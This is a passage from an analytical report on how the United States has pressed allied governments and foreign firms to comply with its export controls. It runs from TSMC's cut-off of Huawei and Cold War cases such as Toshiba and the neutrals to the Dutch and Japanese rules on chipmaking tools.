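The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American companies then needed a licence to sell to it, but TSMC judged that it did not need one because its chips contained less than 25% controlled American content. It kept making the processors that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed for Huawei's phones and network equipment. Huawei's revenue grew by 19% that year.

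The Commerce Department announced the new FDPR on 15 May 2020, and TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that date. The rule let TSMC finish chips already in production if it shipped them by 14 September. In July, TSMC told investors that it planned to ship nothing to Huawei after that deadline.

The first version of the rule covered only chips made to Huawei's designs, so Huawei could still have bought standard phone chips from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan. On 17 August the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips designed by anyone, if they were going to Huawei or into its products. Officials later licensed some sales, including older 4G phone chips from the American company Qualcomm. As with Caterpillar and Komatsu, an American company could now make sales that were closed to a foreign competitor.

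Huawei had stockpiled chips, so the rule took time to affect its revenue, which rose by about 4% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, then fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion. Sales in its consumer business, mostly phones, fell by half, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, accounting for about 94% of the total decline. Part of the drop came from the sale of its Honor phone business in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get the chips. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, helped by phones with processors made in China. Some TSMC chips also reached Huawei through an intermediary, despite the rule.

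### Why companies defied Washington in 1982 and obeyed in 2020

TSMC depended more on American equipment than Alsthom did. In 1980 GE had given Alsthom all the drawings it needed, and the United States could not take them back. TSMC needed a continuing supply of new machines, spare parts and engineers from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and could not replace all of them. But John Brown bought every component of its turbines from GE, and the CIA thought an American cut-off might bankrupt it. John Brown shipped the turbines anyway, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation.

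Existing contracts also made it harder for companies to obey in 1982. John Brown and Nuovo Pignone had promised to deliver by certain dates and faced large claims if they did not. In 2020 the United States gave TSMC four months to finish chips already in production. This removed much of the problem, but it does not explain why TSMC also gave up all future business with one of its largest customers.

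The money at stake explains more. Under the formula used earlier, a company offered no side payment complies when its loss from complying, C, is smaller than the chance of punishment, p, times the loss from punishment, L. Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, or roughly $5 billion out of $35 billion. Assuming that losing American equipment would eventually have cost TSMC nearly all its sales, TSMC should have complied if it saw more than a 14% chance of losing that equipment. A complete cut-off would have been costly for the United States because TSMC also made chips for Apple and Nvidia, but the threat did not need to be very believable to work.

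TSMC's actual loss was even smaller, because other customers wanted the factory space that Huawei had used. Its total sales grew by 31% in dollars in 2020. The European companies, by contrast, were in a recession and had no other buyer for turbines on that scale. C and L were each about as large as John Brown itself, so the company would have complied only if it thought punishment was almost certain. The CIA expected it to ship the turbines even without an order from London.

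The formula also fits the case of Alsthom, which had less than 3% of its sales at stake. The CIA thought the company would probably have obeyed the United States if the French government had let it. This points to the remaining explanation, the attitude of a company's own government. When that government orders a company to deliver, it adds a penalty at home to the other costs of complying with Washington. The order also gives the company an excuse to offer its American partners, and perhaps a way to share its losses with the government. John Brown's managers thought an order might let them claim damages from the British government.

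Dresser France is the best evidence that government orders to deliver mattered. Its American owner had told it to stop, so it had every commercial reason to obey the ban. It shipped because the French government was ready to requisition its compressors. The German and Italian companies are weaker evidence because they shipped without a formal order, though only after the French and British governments had ordered their own companies to deliver.

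TSMC faced no such pressure. Taiwan's government did not order it to supply Huawei and had little reason to, since Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an attack by China. China's government did object. In January 2021 it issued rules, much like Britain's act of 1980, that allow it to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. But it had no control over TSMC's factories in Taiwan and could not offer TSMC a substitute for American machines.

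A company with a great deal to lose in the United States may follow American rules even when its own government objects. After 2018 most large European companies left Iran, although the European Union had told them to ignore American sanctions. The European Union also made no threat like France's to take over Dresser's goods. Nephew thinks European governments are less willing to confront Washington in any practical way than they were in 1982, and that their companies still defer to it.

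The money at stake and the attitude of the company's government therefore seem to matter most, but both favoured Washington in 2020 and both worked against it in 1982, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. A better test would be a company that depended on American tools as heavily as TSMC and whose government ordered it to deliver, but the chip industry has not yet had such a case.

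## Cutting off markets, technology and defence projects: the neutrals, Toshiba and Israel

TSMC gave up Huawei's business partly because it could not make chips without American tools. Some governments have faced a similar choice. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland were neutral in the Cold War and stayed out of CoCom, but their industries needed American technology, and the United States made access to it depend on how they traded with the Soviet bloc. It later used access to its market to punish Japanese and Norwegian companies that had broken CoCom's rules. It also used aid and joint weapons projects to stop Israel from selling arms to China.

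### Sweden and Switzerland accept controls in 1951

Neutral countries sold enough to the communist bloc that they could undermine the embargo. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), a study of American, European and CoCom archives, finds that they supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to communist Europe during the Korean War. European members of CoCom were reluctant to embargo goods that the Soviet Union could buy from a neutral country instead.

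The United States wanted neutral countries to stop reselling American strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and to limit sales of their own. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop the reselling. To get limits on Sweden's own sales as well, the United States delayed and reduced deliveries of strategic materials. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official, unofficially agreed with the American ambassador that Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries where it could. Sweden's exports to the Soviet Union, East Germany and Poland fell from 7.5% of its total exports in 1950 to 4.9% in 1953.

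The ball-bearing maker SKF gave up more trade with Eastern Europe than the Swedish government wanted, according to Stenlås and Nilsson's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala (2005), *East-West Trade and the Cold War*. A quarter of SKF's exports went to Eastern Europe, and the company estimated that 90% of those were bearings on CoCom's lists. A few months into the Korean War, American officials told Sweden that SKF bearings had turned up in Soviet tanks. SKF denied selling bearings made specially for tanks, but it feared an American blacklist, so it offered to stop selling listed bearings to the East except to fill existing orders. No CoCom country had gone that far, and the Swedish foreign ministry was displeased. After Sweden refused to sell Poland bearings, Poland bought them from NATO countries.

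In April 1951 the United States blocked 40 Swiss requests for American goods. Switzerland had already promised to keep its strategic exports to the East at their 1949–50 level. In July its chief trade negotiator, Jean Hotz, agreed orally with the American official Harold Linder to cut exports of the most sensitive goods further.

This cost Switzerland little. Ammann's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala shows that over the next year Swiss companies sold 4.2 million francs' worth of the most sensitive goods, half of what the agreement allowed, and 9.7 million francs' worth of less sensitive goods, out of a permitted 65 million. Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade had fallen from 8.5% in 1947 to 5.7% in 1950, and it stayed below 4% from 1953 to 1970. Ammann blames the decline mostly on communist planning and better opportunities in the West. Switzerland ended the agreement in 1954 but continued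 to restrict some exports.

Jensen-Eriksen thinks the neutrals cooperated mainly because they feared American retaliation, but adds that many of their officials and business leaders disliked communism and were glad to help. Each neutral also negotiated alone, while small CoCom members could join forces against an American proposal. Denmark, a CoCom member, sometimes kept more freedom to trade than neutral Sweden did.

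### Sweden drops the controls and takes them back

In December 1967 the Swedish government stopped following CoCom's lists. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's book on the embargo was about to reveal the government's secret cooperation, and an election was coming. American officials began to process Swedish licence applications more slowly. Individual Swedish companies got around the delays by promising Washington not to re-export American goods without permission.

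One of them, a partly state-owned company called Stansaab (later Datasaab), broke its word after winning a contract for a Soviet air traffic control system in 1975. The United States worried that the Soviet air force could use the system, so it allowed a less capable version but refused to license 24 circuits that the system needed. According to Stenlås and Nilsson, Swedish technicians took the circuits to Moscow "for testing" and left them there.

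The Swedish press exposed this in November 1980. The following summer the United States withheld Sidewinder missiles and the General Electric engine that Sweden wanted for the Gripen, a fighter it was developing. Without the engine, the project was at risk.

Under an informal arrangement made that year, Sweden's defence procurement agency would inspect companies that wanted American technology and certify that they could keep it secure, and the United States would license sales to those that passed. Smugglers still used Sweden as a transit route in 1983, and the country had no law against re-exporting the technology until 1986. Swedish industry had asked for the law, partly because without it companies risked coming under American jurisdiction. In a 1984 survey by the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, 64% of companies said they could not survive without American technology.

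Sweden relaxed its controls when the United States cared less about them and restored them when the United States cared more. This pattern is better evidence of American influence than the 1951 agreement, which Sweden made when the Korean War was frightening all of Europe. It is not conclusive, because a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base in October 1981, which gave Sweden its own reason to cooperate with the West.

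### Finland's submersibles and Austria's transit trade

Finland had more to lose in the East. The Soviet Union accounted for an average of 17% of its foreign trade between 1945 and 1990, and shared a long border with it. In May 1985 the Finnish company Rauma-Repola agreed to build the Soviet Academy of Sciences two small submarines that could dive to six kilometres. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the company told the CIA about the project from the start. American officials did not object, and they seem to have doubted that a steel hull could survive at that depth.

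In February 1986, when American officials realised that the design might work, they asked Rauma-Repola not to deliver the submersibles. They feared that the Soviet Union would use them to cut communications cables or remove the seabed equipment that the United States used to track Soviet submarines. Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract. CIA officials told it that other companies had gone bankrupt after ignoring their advice, and the American ambassador told Finland's president, Mauno Koivisto, that the United States had frozen export licences for goods going to Finland. Koivisto replied that his government had no legal power to stop the sale.

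They reached a compromise in June 1987. Rauma-Repola would deliver the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, and would accept no further orders. In an exchange of letters, Finland also agreed to tighten its export controls. The national industry federation would screen companies' applications and warn the American embassy about sensitive exports. Finland avoided a formal treaty, which would have contradicted its neutrality and might have provoked Moscow.

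In return Finland received what officials called "Gold Card" status. Under a 1985 American law, a country outside CoCom could buy American technology as easily as a member if its controls were comparable. Jensen-Eriksen considers this reward at least as important as the threats, and adds that Finland wanted closer ties with the West anyway. American officials repeatedly admitted to the Finns that little technology was leaking through their country. The Americans wanted Finland's cooperation mainly because CoCom members would resent restrictions that a neutral competitor could ignore.

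Austria had depended on American goodwill since the occupation that followed the Second World War. In *Austria*, a study of American and Austrian records, Rathkolb (2006) reports that between 1948 and 1951 an American committee in Vienna examined more than 4,500 applications to send American goods to Austria and advised against 380. In 1956, after the occupation had ended, the foreign minister told the cabinet that "economic self-preservation" forced Austria to observe the embargo.

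American officials warned Austria in 1984 that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it tightened its controls. They also attached strict conditions to the licences for a chip factory that an Austrian state company was building with an American partner. Austria first put controls on imported embargoed goods, then agreed in 1987 to control goods passing through the country. In 1988 it extended licensing to high-technology exports in general. Stankovsky's *Austria and COCOM* (1990) found that Austria sold relatively little technology to the East, so the new controls were probably a small sacrifice.

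Rathkolb, citing a newspaper article, writes that Sweden already had preferential status by 1987. Jensen-Eriksen says that only Switzerland received it before Finland, and cites a Finnish diplomat's November 1988 report that the Swedes had complained about being left out. The diplomat's report is better evidence than the newspaper article, and it also suggests that rewarding one neutral put pressure on the others by leaving their companies at a disadvantage.

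### The machine tools in a Leningrad shipyard

A submarine's propeller can give away its position because bubbles form and collapse around the turning blades, and sonar can pick up the noise. Carefully shaped blades make less noise, but cutting them requires a large, computer-controlled milling machine that can move in many directions at once.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four such machines to the Soviet Union for about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. The equipment went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters disguised it. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models not on the embargo list. Norway's trade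 ministry listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant.

Hitori Kumagai, a former employee of the trading company that arranged the deal, reported it to CoCom in December 1985. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The United States kept asking, and a Norwegian investigation confirmed his report, which became public in March 1987.

In 1984 the news article *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports* reported that the Reagan administration was seeking power to ban imports from companies that broke American export controls. Toshiba was an easy target because many Americans already resented Japanese competition. Wallerstein and Snyder recall that members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol, a scene that Japanese television showed for months. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports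 from the whole Toshiba group, a ban that Tech Monitor reported would have lasted between two and five years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the day after the vote.

The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988*, was much milder. It banned imports only from the subsidiaries involved, although Galeev and Sastry write that the United States fully banned Toshiba's products.

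| Company | Imports into the United States | Sales to the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Banned for three years | Banned for three years |
| Kongsberg Trading (Kongsberg's sales subsidiary) | Banned for three years | Banned for three years |
| Toshiba Corporation (parent company) | Allowed | Banned for three years |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk (parent company) | Allowed | Banned for three years |

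The sanctions took effect in December 1988, with exceptions that included spare parts, goods ordered under older contracts and some defence products that the United States could not get elsewhere. Americans could still buy Toshiba's computers and televisions. Toshiba and American electronics companies that used its components had lobbied hard against the Senate's version.

Congress also created permanent sanctions for future offenders. Under the U.S. Code, a serious violation after 23 August 1988 could also bring penalties for the offender's parent company and affiliates, so a company that did what Toshiba Machine had done could expect a harsher punishment.

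Japan and Norway changed their laws before the American sanctions began. In 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. It also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading and passed a new export-control law that December. The threat to Toshiba's whole American business probably did more to bring about Japan's reforms than the sanctions Congress finally imposed. But both governments were also embarrassed, and both relied on American help to track Soviet submarines.

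The reforms outlasted CoCom, and Japan still uses the law it strengthened in 1987 to control exports of chipmaking tools. Pressure had been growing to relax American controls, but Wallerstein and Snyder say the Toshiba scandal ended any serious prospect of this under Reagan.

### How much quieter the submarines became

Galeev and Sastry say, as the Pentagon did, that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. Some American estimates put the cost of restoring the lost advantage in the tens of billions of dollars.

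It is hard to prove that the Toshiba machines made Soviet submarines quieter. The machines arrived in the early 1980s, but the submarines had started to become quieter in the late 1970s. John Walker, an American naval officer, had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s, and the Soviet navy may have learned from them how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian investigators also found that other West European companies had sold similar machine tools earlier. And a better propeller does nothing to reduce the noise from a submarine's pumps, gears and turbines.

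Even so, the machines could have helped the shipyard cut good propellers faster and more consistently. To measure their effect, an analyst would need noise recordings of the same class of submarine with the old and new propellers, and navies keep such recordings secret. On the public evidence, the machines probably contributed to an improvement that was already under way, which is a smaller claim than the one Congress heard in 1987. The shipyard kept the machines, so the sanctions could not undo that contribution.

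### Israel's arms sales to China

In the 1990s the state-owned company Israel Aircraft Industries agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar mounted on a Russian-built transport plane. The first aircraft was worth about $250 million, and further orders could have taken the total above $1 billion. Such a plane can detect ships and low-flying aircraft from hundreds of kilometres away and direct fighters towards them. The United States feared that China would use it against American forces in a war over Taiwan.

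Israel said the radar contained no American technology, so Washington could not rely on legal claims over American parts. But Israel received nearly $3 billion a year in American aid. In 2000 Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, proposed withholding $250 million of this aid, the price of the first plane. The subcommittee rejected this, but the Clinton administration kept up the pressure. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, cancelled the sale on 12 July, during peace talks with the Palestinians at Camp David. He needed President Clinton's help in those talks and would have needed a lot of American money to carry out a peace agreement.

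In 2002 Israel agreed to pay China about $350 million, including a refund of advance payments. The cancellation also damaged Israel's reputation as a supplier. Israel's compliance delayed China only briefly, because China developed its own radar and put it on the same type of Russian aircraft, which entered service within a few years.

The agreement to cancel one sale left open what else Israel could sell. In 1994 Israel had sold China the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. In 2004 China sent some of the drones back to Israel for work. Israel called this maintenance, but the Pentagon believed Israel was upgrading the drones and demanded that it keep them.

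This time the United States suspended Israel from the project to develop the F-35 fighter, held up other joint projects and refused to work with Amos Yaron, the most senior civil servant in Israel's defence ministry. Israel returned the drones without the upgrade. In August 2005 the two countries agreed to consult on sensitive exports, and Israel rejoined the F-35 project that November.

Israel set up a separate export-control agency in its defence ministry and in 2007 passed a law requiring licences both to market and to export military technology. The law also gave the foreign ministry a say. Israel has sold China hardly any weapons since. The head of the agency resigned in 2013 after Israeli cooling equipment suitable for missiles reportedly reached China through another country. But the controls have lasted far longer than the promise of 2000, probably because officials now have to approve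 a sale before a company can promote it.

The European Union faced similar pressure over its embargo on arms sales to China, imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France and Germany wanted to lift the embargo, and in December 2004 European leaders said they would work towards doing so. In February 2005 the US House of Representatives condemned the plan by 411 votes to 3, and members of Congress threatened to restrict sales of military technology to Europe. In March China passed a law authorising force against Taiwan if it seceded. The plan lost support and the embargo stayed. American pressure and the Chinese law came only weeks apart, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Some European governments had also opposed the change from the start because of China's human rights record.

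### Whether chipmaking tools fit the pattern

In most of these disputes, the United States asked for something small compared with what it could withhold. Rauma-Repola had to give up future orders for one kind of submarine, while all of Finland's purchases of American technology were at risk. The first Phalcon was worth less than a tenth of Israel's annual American aid. The controls on the neutrals covered many products but did not restrict most trade. Finland, for example, continued to sell ships and paper to the Soviet Union.

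The American request that the Netherlands block exports of EUV lithography machines to China fits this pattern. It concerned one product from one company, which had not yet delivered any there. Complying with requests to stop selling or servicing other chipmaking tools is much more expensive. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose far more than Rauma-Repola did, even if they kept part of their Chinese business.

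Datasaab and Toshiba Machine had also been caught breaking rules, which made it hard for their governments to defend them. ASML's sales to China are legal, and the Dutch government has licensed those that need its permission. Israel and Finland gave way over legal sales too, so pressure can work without a clear offence. But it was easier to explain why a radar plane might be dangerous than it is to show the military value of repairing a machine that prints chips, most of which may go into cars and phones.

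Chipmaking tools most resemble these cases in their makers' dependence on American technology. ASML needs its American light sources at least as much as Sweden needed the engine for its fighter. But the United States also depends on ASML, whereas it did not need much from Sweden, Finland or Israel. Toshiba is the closest comparison. Its American customers helped to narrow a ban on the whole group to a ban on one subsidiary, and ASML's customers would have even more reason to protect their supplier. The United States could threaten Tokyo Electron more easily because Applied Materials and Lam Research make some of the same tools, although chip factories everywhere rely on Tokyo Electron's machines for coating wafers with photoresist.

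The United States could also use defence ties to press Japan, which it protects, and the Netherlands, which flies the F-35. But suspending Israel from the F-35 project did little to weaken America's position against China. A similar suspension would weaken Japan, which the United States would probably need in a war over Taiwan, so Japan has less reason than Israel had to believe such a threat.

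## Negotiating matching controls on chipmaking tools with the Netherlands and Japan

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials spent the next year trying to stop the sale. After they succeeded, they asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more kinds of chipmaking tools, and both agreed to part of the request.

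### The EUV machine that never shipped

The Commerce Department first looked for a way to directly block ASML's sale of a chipmaking machine to China. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the department audited the machine but found too little American content to block the sale under the de minimis rule.

The United States therefore had to rely on persuasion. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019 to explain the security risks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block ASML's sale of a $150 million machine to China. ASML's export licence expired on 30 June, before the company had shipped the machine. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House and received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.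 Soon afterwards his government decided not to renew the licence.

This is the best evidence in the dispute that American efforts changed an ally's decision, because the Dutch had already approved the sale. However, Reuters describes the Americans using arguments and intelligence, not threats. The decision also cost ASML little, as the company still expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020. Fortune (2024) later wrote that American rules had stopped the EUV sales in 2019, but the failed audit suggests they had not, and the outcome depended on the Dutch licence.

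The Dutch cabinet then adopted its own framework for chip technology in December 2020. It aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid undesirable strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the framework two years later in a public letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022).

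### What Washington asked for after October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted what its own toolmakers could sell to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that eleven types of advanced tool needed a licence for any buyer in China. Other tools needed one only if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips, such as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better. SMIC's 14-nanometre factories therefore lost access to nearly all American tools, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy those outside the eleven types.

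The rules also covered parts and people. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes how the Commerce Department extended a rule on weapons of mass destruction to require American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, even if they used no American goods. This affected Dutch companies with American subsidiaries and staff. Schreinemacher told parliament she was asking Washington to clear up the uncertainty and limit the unintended effects on competition.

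CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With American companies shut out of the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese companies might have found it worthwhile to develop competing products. The United States therefore wanted both countries to promise not to supply replacements for the American tools, and to stop selling China the advanced lithography machines that no American company makes. It had imposed its own controls first, partly to show good faith and partly because Chinese factories were buying tools as fast as they could.

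### The January 2023 understanding

On 12 December 2022, a Dutch newspaper reported that the Netherlands had agreed to new restrictions. Eight days later, two ministers told parliament that no policy change was imminent, in their answers to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022). Dutch and Japanese officials met US national security adviser Jake Sullivan in Washington in late January. Fortune (2023) reported that a White House spokesman thanked them for coming but would not say whether there was a deal.

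ASML was more forthcoming, saying that the governments had an agreement, not yet final, that covered advanced tools "including but not limited to" lithography, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. But Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said on 14 February that Japan had made no decision, according to his ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023).

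Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to settle. The governments published no text. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that these included limits on advanced lithography and a promise not to backfill, but outsiders had to infer the rest from the rules that followed.

Japan published draft rules on 31 March (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of tool, which the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks down as 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

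Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023 in another letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The order appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It was narrower than Japan's and covered mainly immersion lithography and a few kinds of deposition.

### How the Dutch rule sorts lithography machines

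The order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), uses two measurements to decide which DUV machines need a licence. One is resolution, which it calculates with the Rayleigh formula, setting k₁ at its physical minimum of 0.25. The result is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, for a DUV immersion machine and about 52 for a dry one. The upper limit is 45 nanometres, so only immersion machines meet this part of the test.

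The other measurement is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning. The 2023 order covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. That included ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older 1970i and 1980i, which have the same resolution and are only somewhat less accurate.

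The United States then closed this gap itself in October 2023 by claiming authority over the older machines, regardless of their American content, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The claim excluded machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. The Netherlands did this on 7 September 2024, when the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the Dutch rule to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres.

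ASML (2024) announced that from then on it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i. It called this a technical change and did not revise its financial forecasts. The change mattered more to the Dutch government, which, by adopting the control, regained the power to decide which of these machines ASML could sell.

### Servicing, and the exemption of December 2024

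In April 2024 the United States made a more difficult request, with Fortune reporting that it was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took full effect. The Dutch partly complied. In October the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, answered the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024) by explaining that the rules already covered servicing indirectly. Engineers often need special parts, software or technical information from the Netherlands, and ASML needs a licence to export these for a controlled machine. Klever added that officials judged each application separately and that the licence requirement did not mean an application would be refused.

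On 2 December 2024 the United States put 140 more companies on its Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to almost any chipmaking tool that contains a chip. It exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption rewarded countries whose controls Washington considered equivalent, and the rule's breadth showed them what they might face without it. But the exemption also meant that a Dutch or Japanese company could still sell unlisted tools to many of the newly listed Chinese companies unless its own government objected.

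Six weeks later the Netherlands published its third list in the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), which took effect on 1 April 2025. The list added equipment for finding very small defects, checking overlay and cleaning wafers, and more deposition tools and software for designing DUV masks. It also covered any equipment that lets a controlled lithography machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. Without that provision, China could have made its existing machines more productive while the Netherlands restricted new ones.

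In November 2025 the most accurate immersion machines moved from the Dutch control list to the EU's common list, which binds all 27 members, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The older immersion machines and most of the 2025 additions stayed on the Dutch list.

The three countries' rules still differ in important ways:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
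|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | 11 advanced types in October 2022, more since | Immersion lithography; some deposition, cleaning and inspection | 23 types in 2023, across six steps of chipmaking |
| Destinations | Mainly China | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with a simpler process for 42 countries and territories |
| Unlisted tools | Need a licence for advanced Chinese factories | No rule by type of factory | No rule by type of factory |
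| Components, software and know-how | Need a licence for listed tools and advanced factories | Special parts, software and technology for listed tools need a licence | Software and technology for listed tools need a licence |
| Servicing in advanced Chinese factories | Not allowed for American companies | Allowed, subject to licences for controlled parts, software and technology | Allowed, subject to licences for controlled software and technology |
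| Staff | Americans need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
| Tools made in other countries | The FDPR covers many of them | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

The last row shows a possible way around the allied controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that a Dutch or Japanese company could keep supplying China by setting up a subsidiary abroad. The company would probably need to make the tools there too, since sending technology out of the Netherlands or Japan can require a licence.

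### Why alignment took so long

The Japanese rules took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven. The delay was partly legal, because both countries had mostly limited their controls to goods on lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. Wassenaar decides by consensus, as CoCom did, but Russia is a member. Schreinemacher told parliament that the Netherlands would propose its controls there and that Russia could block them.

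The Netherlands got around this with Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. It then had to inform the European Commission and the other member states. Those states could copy its list under a provision that no country had yet used. Schreinemacher doubted that many would, because few of them had companies that made such machines. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors* describes Japan's 2023 rules as a departure from the country's past approach.

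The Dutch and Japanese governments can both control goods outside the Wassenaar lists, as their 2023 rules show, although CSIS claimed in its 2026 commentary that neither can. Allen and Goldston find that allies often lack an equivalent of the Entity List or the FDPR but can generally add chipmaking tools to their own control lists. They conclude that missing legal powers alone cannot explain why allies' policies differ from America's. The Dutch experience supports this. The controls Schreinemacher announced took almost six months to come into force, but once the legal basis existed, the September 2024 extension took effect the day after publication.

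Fear of China probably explains the secrecy more than the delay. The Netherlands and Japan both wrote rules that do not name China, and the Dutch government repeatedly described its measures as country-neutral. China still objected. Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reports that China's commerce ministry called the Japanese rules an abuse of export controls and urged Japan to drop them. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, which also formally applied to every country.

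In September 2024, Dutch members of parliament asked their government about a newspaper report that Beijing had threatened to shut ASML out of China (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen*, 2024). A year later, partly because of American pressure, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and CSIS reports that the resulting chip shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico. The dispute showed Dutch officials how quickly China could hurt other industries, though it did not involve lithography.

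The allies also doubted that the sacrifices were equal. The Dutch member of parliament Laurens Dassen complained in 2024 that American companies had kept selling China advanced etching tools after the United States had stopped the EUV sale. He said Washington restricted these tools only in October 2022, after Dutch companies had asked for fair treatment. Klever refused to discuss the two governments' conversations. Dassen's complaint has some merit, because China needs etching tools for multiple patterning, its main substitute for EUV.

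A reporter in Japan reminded Nishimura that China had accounted for 33% of Japanese toolmakers' foreign sales in the 2021 financial year. The reporter also blamed the decline of Japan's chip industry on an earlier agreement with the United States. Nishimura gave other reasons for the decline, such as scattered investment and too little cooperation with outsiders, but agreed that American hostility to Japanese industrial policy had played a part.

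American enforcement did not help the negotiations, because an ally that had given up sales could reasonably ask why American companies were still selling to China. Fuller (2023) found that the United States had licensed its own toolmakers surprisingly freely after October 2022, and blamed this for SMIC's ability to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

### What China bought in the meantime

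Chinese factories used the time to buy equipment. The industry association SEMI counted $28 billion of spending on chipmaking equipment in China in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and almost $50 billion in 2024. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch order took effect.

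ASML sold China about €17.4 billion of machines and services in 2023 and 2024, about €11.6 billion more than if annual sales had stayed at their 2022 level. Not all of the increase was stockpiling. ASML had been unable to fill many Chinese orders during the earlier chip shortage, and in 2023 it delivered machines that customers had ordered long before. Many of these machines went to factories making older chips, which the rules were not meant to stop.

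The rush to buy the most advanced machines is easier to connect to the rules. The Dutch order took effect in September 2023, but ASML had licences to ship some advanced immersion machines until January 2024. Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that a few weeks before the deadline American officials asked ASML to cancel some of these deliveries, and that it did. The number of machines is unknown. The Dutch government had allowed the sales, so American officials were pressing ASML to do more than Dutch law required.

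The delay therefore gave China a larger fleet, and the allies' decision to keep allowing servicing made that fleet more valuable.

### How much was pressure and how much shared concern

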